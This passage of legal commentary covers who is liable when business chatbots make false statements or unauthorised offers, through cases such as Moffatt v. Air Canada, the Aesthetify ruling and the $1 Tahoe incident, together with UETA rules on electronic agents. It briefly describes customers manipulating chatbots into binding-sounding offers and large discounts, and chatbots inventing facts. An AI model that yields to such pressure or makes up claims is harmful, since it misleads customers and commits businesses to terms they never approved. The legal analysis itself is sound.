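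Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that boilerplate disclaimers should not protect a business whose chatbot speaks for it through an official channel. The business chose the software and can test and monitor it, while customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. This argument is convincing for a disclaimer buried in the terms of use, but less so for a prominent notice about discounts, because the notice gives customers the information Hinojosa says they lack.

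A disclaimer also loses force if the business acts as though it were untrue. Courts already look past contract terms that deny an agency relationship. Kleinberger explains that the parties' label is never decisive if the facts show agency. That rule concerns real agency rather than the appearance of it, but the same reasoning should apply to disclaimers. If the shop's notice rules out discounts but the shop honours them every week, regular customers will reasonably believe its conduct over the notice.

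### A Tahoe for one dollar

In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. He then proposed to buy a new Tahoe SUV for $1. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer did not provide the vehicle.

The buyer would almost certainly lose in court. The dealer had made some kind of manifestation by putting the chatbot on its website, but the other two elements are missing. The buyer had dictated the agreement himself, so he could hardly trace any belief in the chatbot's authority to the dealer. The price was also too absurd for such a belief to be reasonable. Helms and colleagues compare the deal to *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), in which a man sued unsuccessfully for a Harrier jet that a television advertisement had jokingly offered for Pepsi points. They see almost no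 chance that a court would enforce an agreement obtained in bad faith like this.

They are less certain about a buyer who offers the full sticker price and gets the same reply. Their answer depends on what the dealer had said the chatbot was for. If the dealer had presented it as a way to buy a car, the buyer would have a good case. If the chatbot was only there to answer questions and book test drives, a reasonable buyer would expect a salesperson to complete the deal.

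### An 80 per cent discount

Hinojosa retells an incident known only from a post on Reddit's UK legal advice forum on 6 February 2026, apparently by the owner of a small British business. A customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's AI assistant to create a discount and keep raising it. The assistant produced a coupon code when the discount reached 80 per cent. The checkout system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of over £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

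If the post is accurate, the customer would probably lose, though the case is closer than the Tahoe case. The shop had offered the assistant to the public as an official channel, and a coupon code looks like something only the shop could issue. If the assistant had offered a 10 per cent discount and the checkout had accepted the code, the shop would have had little basis for refusing to honour it.

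Several warnings count against the customer. The discount was enormous, and the customer knew it had grown only through an hour of pressure. The clearest warning came when the shop's own checkout rejected the code. A reasonable customer would then have contacted the owner instead of putting the code in a comment box. Hinojosa argues generally that customers should be able to trust such assistants, but she too accepts that this customer's behaviour made the dispute easier to resolve. The shop might also have had a defence of mistake, which is separate from authority.

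The parties may also not have made a contract. An online order is usually only the customer's offer, which the shop can accept or refuse. If taking the deposit did not count as acceptance, the owner could reject the order even if the assistant had authority to give the discount.

### Quinn's buy-back offer

The customer has a much better claim to reasonable belief in the last of the three incidents. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reported it in June. Zack Giacomelli faced a large repair bill for his 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy the car back. The car was already at the dealership for the repair, according to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3*. Someone called Quinn texted him questions about the car and then offered C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on it.

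Giacomelli asked for $28,000. The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot* reports that Quinn allegedly replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 that day to "lock in" the deal. Moments later a sales consultant called to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made an error. The dealership offered $20,000 instead. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) adds that the chatbot had apparently confused the balance on his loan with the dealership's price for the car.

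Quinn very probably had apparent authority to quote a price. The dealership had given it a human name and let it answer Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his car, and Carscoops reports that he did not know he was negotiating with AI. He could therefore judge the offer as if a salesperson had made it. The offer was about 36 per cent above the dealership's later figure, but used-car valuations vary and the dealership had the car in its workshop. He might have noticed that the price matched his loan exactly, but a dealer could sensibly offer to clear a customer's loan in return for the car, and Quinn had described the deal that way, with no money owing and no cash back.

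Giacomelli's contract claim would probably fail for a different reason. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from the Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario (UCDA), points out that a counteroffer rejects the original offer. Giacomelli gave up the right to accept $27,162.79 when he asked for $28,000. The association also says Ontario law required a signed written contract, and there was none.

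The association's account does not mention "sounds reasonable", which could be an acceptance of $28,000. But the invitation to "lock in" the deal that afternoon suggests that both sides still had to take a further step before it became binding, and the dealership called before they took it. If Giacomelli had texted "yes" to the first offer, the only clear obstacle to his claim would have been the lack of a signed contract. He did not need to go to court, because the dealership reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

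### Does the doctrine fit a tool?

These rules come from the law on human agents, and an AI agent is legally only a tool. DeMott nevertheless thinks that apparent authority can provide "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a tool in dealings with others. As Mik explains in her review, this approach is attractive because counterparties do not know what instructions the software received or whether it is working properly. Under a rule based on appearances, they do not have to find out.

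One of Mik's two objections is that people have to see the principal and the agent as two entities before they can believe that the agent has authority from the principal. She doubts that anyone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website thinks of the bot as separate from Amazon. She cites the Air Canada decision, in which the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The difficulty would be even greater if the software worked in the background, or if two AI agents dealt with each other.

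How much this matters depends on how the business presents its software. Giacomelli saw two entities because he thought he was texting an employee, and the dealership encouraged that belief by giving the software a human name. Mik's point is more persuasive for the Raleigh emails, which carried only the landlord's name. But if the tenant reasonably saw a single entity, she can argue that the message was the landlord's own, so she does not need to prove anyone's authority.

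Mik's other objection is that the doctrine may be redundant because a tool's user is liable anyway. English lawyers sometimes combine the agency and tool explanations. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, attribute an AI agent's contracts to its deployer under *Freeman & Lockyer*, an agency case, but also call the AI an instrument.

Mik is right that the tool view does not need agency law here, but it still needs a limit. Otherwise, the dealer would have to sell someone a Tahoe for $1. The Restatement suggests a limit based on notice, in an example that Helms and colleagues retell. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who sends him the bill. The dog then starts going on its own. Although a dog cannot be an agent, the owner must pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that the owner had not sent the dog.

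If the shopkeeper had known, the owner would presumably owe nothing. The requirement of reasonable belief has much the same effect as this exception. So does the objective test of agreement, since no reasonable person would take a reply they had dictated as a dealer's real consent. There may be a historical reason for this overlap. Scholars have long disagreed about whether apparent authority comes from estoppel or from the objective approach to contracts, and Barnes (2019) finds in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority* that historically it has little to do with estoppel. On her account, courts judged agents' authority by outward appearances before they judged contracts that way. The old cases on titles, unusual transactions and warning signs are therefore useful guides to what a customer can reasonably believe, even for a court that sees the AI agent as a tool.

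The two approaches can still give different answers when the business has done nothing beforehand to suggest to the counterparty that the agent has authority. Say the furniture shop's AI agent is only supposed to monitor stock, but it emails a manufacturer that has never heard of the shop and orders 50 sofas. Apparent authority is doubtful because the shop did nothing to make the manufacturer believe the agent could place orders, except perhaps give it a company email address. On the tool view, the email is the shop's own order, and the shop has to pay if it looks like an ordinary one.

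## What have courts decided about false statements by chatbots?

A Canadian tribunal and a German court have held businesses responsible for false statements by chatbots on their own websites. A Chinese court rejected a claim against the company behind a general-purpose chatbot. None of these rulings enforced a chatbot's promise as a contract. The two successful claims were about false information, so the claimants did not have to prove that the chatbot had authority to make a deal.

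### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued.

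The chatbot's answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in it linked to another page of the same website, which said that requests could not be made after the trip. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

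Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still emailing the airline about it in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed out that the answer had contained a link to the correct policy, and the airline would not pay the difference. Moffatt had applied a day before the flight home, so even the correct policy might not have ruled out a refund for that flight, a point Rivers does not discuss.

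Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false statement that someone else relies on. Following a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, *Queen v. Cognos*, he required Moffatt to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
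- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed a duty of care because the claimant was its customer, and it had already admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading. The main dispute was about reliance, because the correct policy was one click away. Rivers wrote that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

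Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot's summary seems reasonable, even though a page setting out a policy is usually more reliable than a summary of it. The summary looked complete, and Moffatt was booking a flight for the next day. People normally follow a link when they need more information, and nothing in the chatbot's answer suggested that the linked page would contradict it.

### The "separate legal entity" argument

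Air Canada claimed that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The case became famous for this separate-entity argument, though Air Canada had not quite made it. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

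The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been chatting with an employee, because a company is generally liable for an employee's careless misstatement to a customer in the course of the job. Air Canada was therefore asking for more protection when it used software than it would have had with staff.

### How the tribunal reached C$812.02

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. He took C$380 as the base price of each flight, since Air Canada had offered no other figure, and added taxes and charges. He then subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid, which left C$650.88 in damages. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the award to C$812.02.

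The calculation contains two C$10 errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's damages. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the outbound flight at the reduced fare would have cost C$464.23, not C$474.23. The damages should have been C$670.88.

The award is also roughly what Moffatt would have received on an expectation claim if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise. The reliance and expectation measures give the same amount if Moffatt would otherwise have claimed the reduced fare before flying. But Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. That finding makes a strict reliance award harder to calculate, because Moffatt took both flights and so got something for the money.

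### How much weight the decision can bear

*Moffatt* is a small claims decision that does not bind any court. The tribunal hears such claims up to C$5,000, as McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. In a mailing list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial.

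The decision is also one in tort. Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made an offer or that Air Canada had a contractual duty to pay the refund. The airline tried to rely on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. An airline that produced its terms might do better, depending on how clearly they dealt with the chatbot's answers.

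The reasoning is weakest on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested it. The law firm DLA Piper suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say, meaning liable even if they were careful.

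Suppose a furniture shop tests its chatbot on 5,000 typical questions and corrects every error it finds. The chatbot then wrongly tells a customer that a sofa will fit through her door, and she pays £60 for a wasted delivery. The shop could argue that it took reasonable care, and that argument might succeed in an ordinary negligence case. *Moffatt* gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

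The chatbot may not have been an AI agent in the modern sense either. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. It may have chosen from answers that staff had written in advance. In a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A company whose AI model composes its own answers could therefore try to distinguish the case, and a company in Germany soon made a similar argument.

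### The doctors who were not specialists

The managing directors of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company in Recklinghausen, are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 the AI chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications. It described them first as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and finally in aesthetic treatments. Each answer ended by offering an appointment. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the second and third specialist titles do not exist in Germany.

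The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. The company switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". It admitted the error and called it a regrettable technical slip. But it would not sign an undertaking with a penalty for repeating the claims, or pay €260 towards the cost of the letter, so the association sued.

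The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on 12 May 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The association had claimed unfair competition. German law forbids a business to mislead consumers about matters such as its qualifications if this could lead them to make a decision they otherwise would not. The association therefore did not need to find a patient who had believed the chatbot and lost money. The court prohibited the false titles, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260.

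### Why the chatbot was not a third party

Aesthetify mainly argued that the chatbot's answers were not its own conduct. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, and that no human had decided what it would say. It also said that the outside firm that built the chatbot had trained it only on Aesthetify's web pages and FAQs. Those texts contained nothing false about the directors.

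The judges held that a business can act through technical means, including this chatbot. They relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. No human had approved the individual contracts, but the provider had decided to offer the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the earlier software, unlike the chatbot, might have used text written by people. They did not think this mattered, since both systems answered customers without human involvement and each business had chosen to use its system.

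They also found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot, because it had easily stopped the false answers after the warning letter. This argument is less convincing, because a company may be able to block one known error without being able to prevent every unknown one.

The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if they had treated the case as one about failing to prevent someone else's violation. Patients considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctors are specialists, so a careful company would have expected the question and the risk of an invented answer. It could have added the instruction and the filter before launch.

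The difference between these two grounds could matter in other cases, where no one could have foreseen the chatbot's error. The error still counts as a misleading statement if the chatbot's answers are the business's own conduct, but the business may not be liable if liability depends on failing to take reasonable precautions. Foreseeability would still matter even on the court's main view if a patient sought compensation under German unfair competition law, because the patient would have to prove intention or negligence.

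### Do customers trust chatbots?

Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would have checked the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The judges found no basis in general experience for this claim. They thought many people particularly trust computer-generated answers because they see machines as less prone to error than humans. They added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it.

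The judgment cites no survey for this view of consumers, and public attitudes may change as people use AI more. The point about the company's own choice is stronger, because a business that invites customers to ask a chatbot about its services cannot easily argue that sensible customers would have ignored the answers.

The judges left open whether a business is responsible for a false answer that the user provokes with a leading question. The questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral, so the ruling would not help the Chevrolet customer who told a chatbot to agree with everything he said.

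The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper described the case that month as on appeal, but CMS did not say whether an appeal had been filed. Under German procedural rules, the deadline for filing was mid-November at the latest. No ruling from the Federal Court had emerged by early December.

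### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable in December 2025. A user in China had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. According to the news site Sixth Tone, he challenged the answer and eventually presented evidence that it was false. The chatbot then promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, although CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan.

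The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself make a binding promise. It also refused to attribute the promise to the company, because the chatbot was not the company's agent or messenger and there was no evidence that the company had used it to communicate an intention to pay compensation. The court found that the user could not reasonably treat such an uncertain, machine-generated statement as a commitment by the company.

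The claim over the false information also failed. The court required proof of fault, and CTILS explains that the company had shown prominent warnings about accuracy and used the industry's usual methods to reduce errors. The user had also suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

These facts differ greatly from those in *Moffatt*. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund policy, which the airline could check. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about almost everything, and its developer cannot verify every campus address. The promise of compensation was also unrelated to any service the company sold, and the user already had evidence that the campus did not exist.

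One part of the court's reasoning could apply beyond such chatbots. If AI output is too unpredictable for people ever to reasonably rely on a promise in it, they could not reasonably rely on a promise from any seller's AI agent. But the court based its decision on the particular circumstances, and it left open whether people could reasonably rely on software that a company uses to convey a specific intention. An AI agent that a furniture shop sets up to offer customers discounts could be an example.

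### Rulings on complaints and defamation

Customers do not always receive compensation when a company's own chatbot gives them a wrong answer. In March 2026, the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2026) rejected a claim for damages by a customer of the online bank Bunq who had been unable to access her savings for more than two months. She blamed wrong and incomplete advice from the bank's chatbots and inadequate help from the bank. Kifid upheld part of her complaint, which also concerned a late response to a data protection request.

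German courts have also ruled against companies whose AI systems made false claims about other people or organisations:

- A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable for a false claim that an association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).
- A Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports.
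- The Regional Court of Aachen issued an interim injunction after Google's AI Mode described a senior doctor as a convicted sex offender. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, explains that the system had apparently mixed him up with a former colleague.

The claimants in these cases were the subjects of the false statements, not customers who had relied on them. The rulings therefore support the view that an operator can be responsible for what its AI system writes, but they do not help decide when a customer should have checked it.

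Courts in many countries have not ruled on this question. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported case in South Africa by October 2026. They think South African courts could well follow *Moffatt*, since the country's law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and includes a statute against misleading consumers.

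### The United States

No American court appears to have decided whether a business must compensate a customer who relied on its chatbot's false statement. DLA Piper knew of no such decision in June 2026, and the Raleigh rent dispute had produced no reported ruling by early December. Most pending American chatbot cases concern other matters, such as defamation, harm to users' mental health and practising medicine or law without a licence.

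A claim like the one in *Moffatt* could be harder to win in some American states. The usual starting point is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law. It covers people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business, but only when the information is meant to guide others "in their business transactions". New York courts also require a special relationship between the parties, and an ordinary sale is usually not enough to create one. A customer there might do better under the state's consumer protection statute, which prohibits deceptive business practices and does not require proof of negligence.

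Under California's statute AB 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm a claimant alleges. The rule covers both the developer and the business that put the chatbot on its website, and it would stop a Californian company from defending itself as Aesthetify did.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The customer must still prove every part of a claim, including negligence where the claim requires it. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The furniture shop could not argue that the AI, rather than the shop, told the customer the sofa would fit, but it could still argue that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and could not have foreseen this answer. These arguments are similar enough that courts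 will probably have to decide how to distinguish them.

Utah's 2024 AI law has a similar rule for consumer protection. A business accused of breaking the state's main consumer statutes cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

### Must a business say that it is using AI?

From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*, a Dutch government page for businesses on bz.nl, explains that websites must clearly inform customers. It also reports that the country's data protection and consumer regulators are concerned that chatbots with personal names, emojis and a casual tone can be hard to tell from people.

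The Act places this duty on the system's "provider", which often means the developer. But a business that has a chatbot built for it and launches it under its own name also counts as a provider. Aesthetify would probably qualify, and so might a European landlord whose AI agent sent tenants unlabelled emails like the ones in Raleigh.

American rules vary by state:

- California has prohibited the use of bots to sell goods or services since 2019 if the user intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication. Clear disclosure avoids liability.
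- Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions.
- Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires a clear notice if a chatbot used in trade could make a reasonable consumer think they were dealing with a human.

A notice that a chatbot is AI does not usually make it unreasonable to believe what it says. Both sides in *Moffatt* accepted that no employee had been in the chat, but the tribunal found the customer's reliance reasonable. The Hamm judges likewise assumed that consumers knew they were reading a computer's answer.

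If a business doesn't disclose that its chatbot is AI, the omission can help the legal case of a customer who, like the BMW owner in Toronto, thinks a salesperson is texting. Breaking a disclosure law does not automatically turn a chatbot's promise into a contract, but the business will have a harder time arguing that the customer should have been more cautious with an answer from AI.

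## What do electronic transactions statutes say about contracts made by software?

In the United States, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviews the deal first. This rule comes mainly from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that every state except New York has enacted. The act was written with online shops and automatic stock systems in mind, but its definitions are broad enough to cover AI agents.

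UETA prevents a party from rejecting a contract merely because it is electronic or because a machine helped to make it. According to its prefatory note, the act is "NOT a general contracting statute" and leaves the ordinary rules of contract alone. A customer who wants to enforce a discount offered by a shop's AI agent therefore still needs other law to show that the two sides reached an agreement, and the shop can still plead mistake.

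### What counts as an electronic agent?

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages "without review or action by an individual". The official comments give two examples: an online bookseller's website that takes and confirms a customer's order, and a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier when stock information falls within set limits. An AI agent that negotiates the price of a sofa fits the definition, and so does a simple web form, because the test is whether a human reviews what the program does, regardless of its sophistication.

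Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The comments call it a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has "no independent volition of its own". DeMott takes the same position on AI agents.

The drafters assumed that such programs could act only within their preset programming but expected this might change. Citing a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, they described computers that could learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. Courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to take account of these abilities. The drafters did not say whether the user would still be responsible for everything such a program did. The comment concerns the definition and leaves the effect on the user to later sections, so the drafters probably meant only that more capable software would still count as an electronic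 agent.

An AI agent that fills a basket and waits for its user to press "buy" is probably outside the definition for that purchase, because the user has reviewed the order. But a shopper who only gives instructions in advance, such as a budget set in the morning, has not reviewed the order that her AI agent places in the afternoon. The federal definition in the U.S. Code makes this clearer than UETA does, because it refers to review "at the time of the action or response".

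### Whose act is it?

Under section 9, an electronic record such as an email or an online order is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the comments, a person's acts include what their electronic agent does, so nobody can treat the machine as the sender. The comments attribute an emailed purchase order to the buyer whether the buyer or an authorised employee types it, or the buyer's computer issues it automatically when stock runs low.

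The last example resembles the furniture shop whose AI agent was supposed to monitor stock but emailed a manufacturer to order 50 sofas. But the computer in the comment had instructions to place orders, and the shop's AI agent did not. Section 9 does not address whether this difference matters, and according to the comment, the section leaves existing attribution rules unchanged. The manufacturer can cite the comment's description of an electronic agent as a tool, but it would be relying mostly on the common law's tool view.

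The shop could still try to prove that a hacker sent the email. Evidence about passwords, codes or a call back to the sender would help a court decide, though no security procedure is conclusive under UETA. Even if the email was the shop's act, its legal effect depends on the surrounding circumstances under section 9. A court might find, for instance, that the email was only an inquiry about prices.

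### Contracts that no human reviewed

Section 14 covers contracts made by software. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, for example when a shopper clicks a button that she knows will complete a purchase. The section leaves the contract's terms to the law that would otherwise apply. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats the model's rules almost word for word.

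According to the comment to section 14, the section defeats any claim that a contract failed because no human intended to make it at the time, since the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

This could matter in the Raleigh rent dispute because North Carolina has adopted UETA (Gabriel 2000). If the AI agent Olivia did write to Laura Mack, her landlord could hardly argue that there was no agreement just because no employee had read the emails. But section 14 would not remove the other obstacles to Mack's contract claim, such as the apparent lack of consideration.

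The law firm Proskauer finds a weakness in the comment about intention. A company that uses a stock-control program may well have set the program's rules itself, so both the programming and the use reflect the company's wishes. With a shopping agent, the developer does most of the programming, but a customer uses it. The developer might design the agent to favour retailers that pay for this, even when their prices are worse. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch would shift liability for a purchase from the user to the developer, though a larger one might raise harder questions.

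The question is easier for the shop because, under the objective test, it can rely on the order it received, no matter whose wishes shaped it. The mismatch is mainly a reason for the customer to complain to the developer.

### Federal law and New York

Congress passed a similar rule in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000. Section 101(h) bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The rule applies to transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, but a state that enacts UETA can replace it with its own.

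E-SIGN sets this attribution condition but does not explain when an electronic agent's action is attributable to someone. According to TinyFish, a Senate report on an earlier version of the bill treated this as a matter for existing common law. A customer therefore cannot use section 101(h) to prove that an AI agent's offer was the shop's. Once she has established that, the section prevents the shop from objecting that software made the deal.

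New York's Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives electronic records the same force as other records, but it neither authorizes nor prohibits electronic agents. Proskauer thinks New York courts could use E-SIGN to fill the gap, and notes that a state appellate court has already treated E-SIGN's rule on electronically signed contracts as part of New York law. Most online purchases affect interstate commerce, so E-SIGN's section 101(h) should cover them directly. But E-SIGN has no equivalent of UETA's section on errors, so a New Yorker who places a wrong order must rely on other law for relief.

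### Ordering 100 mugs instead of one

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. In the comments' example, a change occurs if a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's computer system changes the order to 1,000, and an error occurs if the buyer types 1,000 by accident.

Section 10(2) gives an individual a right to undo some errors made in dealing with another person's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper wants one $40 mug but enters 100 as the quantity on a shop's website. The site immediately charges her $4,000 and sends the order to the warehouse. She is the kind of person the rule protects because she made the error herself while dealing with the shop's electronic agent.

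Her right then depends on whether the site gave her a chance to prevent or correct the error. A page showing "100 mugs, $4,000" and asking her to confirm would normally be enough, as would a message she had to accept before the purchase was complete. If the site offered either, section 10(2) does not apply, and she must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive is stricter, requiring member states to make online sellers give customers a way to correct input errors before ordering.

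If the mug shop's site had no such step, the shopper must do the following when she discovers the error:

- promptly tell the shop about the error and that she did not intend to be bound by the order;
- take reasonable steps to return the mugs, or destroy them if the shop asks, following its reasonable instructions;
- avoid using the mugs or getting any other benefit from them.

Under the last condition, if she keeps one mug and uses it, she has benefited from the order and can no longer undo it under section 10(2). The safe course is to return all 100 and order one again. Some purchases cannot be undone this way. A customer who accidentally buys a market report and reads it cannot give back what she has learned, and the comments also exclude goods that change in value before the customer can return them.

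Section 10(4) forbids a shop from removing this right in its terms of sale. The right also covers people buying for a business, such as a hotel owner who types the wrong number while ordering mugs for her guests.

UETA's word "opportunity" may favour shops too much. In *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA*, Kaner, who attended some of the drafting meetings, compared it with a rival draft statute's requirement of a "reasonable method" of detecting and correcting or avoiding errors. He cited 1990s research by the web design expert Jakob Nielsen, which found that only about 20 per cent of internet users could complete and submit an online form. A confusing confirmation page might satisfy UETA, although a court could find that a page most shoppers misread gives them no real opportunity.

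### What if the shopper's own AI agent made the error?

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider a different version of the mug order, in which the customer asks for one mug and her own AI shopping assistant orders 100. They argue that section 10(2) lets her reverse the purchase if the assistant gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* similarly tells companies that individuals may avoid transactions entered into by their AI agents if they had no way to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error".

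On the narrower reading, section 10(2) covers only errors made by the user. In this version, the customer's own program, rather than the customer herself, typed the wrong number. The "electronic agent of another person" is the shop's website, which processed the order correctly.

The text and comments strongly support the narrower reading. Section 10(2) requires "an error made by the individual", and the comments limit it to human error. Under the comments, an error caused by the electronic agent is a "system error", governed by section 10(1), where it applies, or by the general law of mistake. The conditions for undoing an order also imply that the other person is the seller, since the individual must notify that person and return what that person supplied. The customer would return the 99 unwanted mugs to the seller, not to the company that developed her shopping assistant.

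The customer could argue that the assistant's error was legally her own, because section 9 treats an electronic agent's act as the act of the person using it. But that would make the comment about system errors pointless, since every electronic agent's error would then be a person's error. Even if a court accepted the argument, she would have to show that the shop's website had offered no opportunity to correct the order, and the assistant's lack of a confirmation step would be irrelevant.

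Maine's version of the section weakens part of the case for the narrower reading. As reproduced in Maine Statutes, it refers to the electronic agent "of a person", without the word "another". A Maine customer who accidentally tells her own assistant to buy 100 mugs could therefore argue that she made an error in dealing with an electronic agent the section covers. If she asked for one mug and the assistant ordered 100, she still did not make the error.

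A good practical reason for the broader reading is that developers could easily add a confirmation step and customers need protection from unexpected bills. But the shop would usually bear the cost. It would have to refund $4,000 and take back 100 mugs because software it did not choose lacked a safeguard, even if the shop's own site had displayed a confirmation page and the assistant had clicked through it. The comments describe section 10(2) as an incentive for the business using an electronic agent to protect the people who deal with that agent. The broader reading would misplace that incentive by making the shop pay for a flaw in the customer's software.

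Stern and Greenwood call the implications of these rules "complex and largely untested". Proskauer says more cautiously that section 10 "may be relevant" when an AI agent misunderstands an instruction. In one of its examples, someone asks an AI agent for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and it orders 101 two-packs. On either reading, Stern and Greenwood's advice to let customers review a purchase before it is final is sensible, because review prevents errors and a customer who approves an order will find it hard to claim later that she did not want it.

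### What section 10 still offers

A customer whose AI agent makes a mistake may be able to use section 10(1), which covers both human and machine errors. It applies if the parties agreed to use a security procedure that can detect errors. Suppose a café owner and a mug shop agree that the shop will telephone her to confirm any order above $500. Her AI agent mistakenly places such an order for 100 mugs, and the shop sends them without calling. If she followed the agreed procedure and the call would have revealed the error, she can avoid the order. Few one-off shoppers have such an agreement, but businesses that trade regularly could easily make one.

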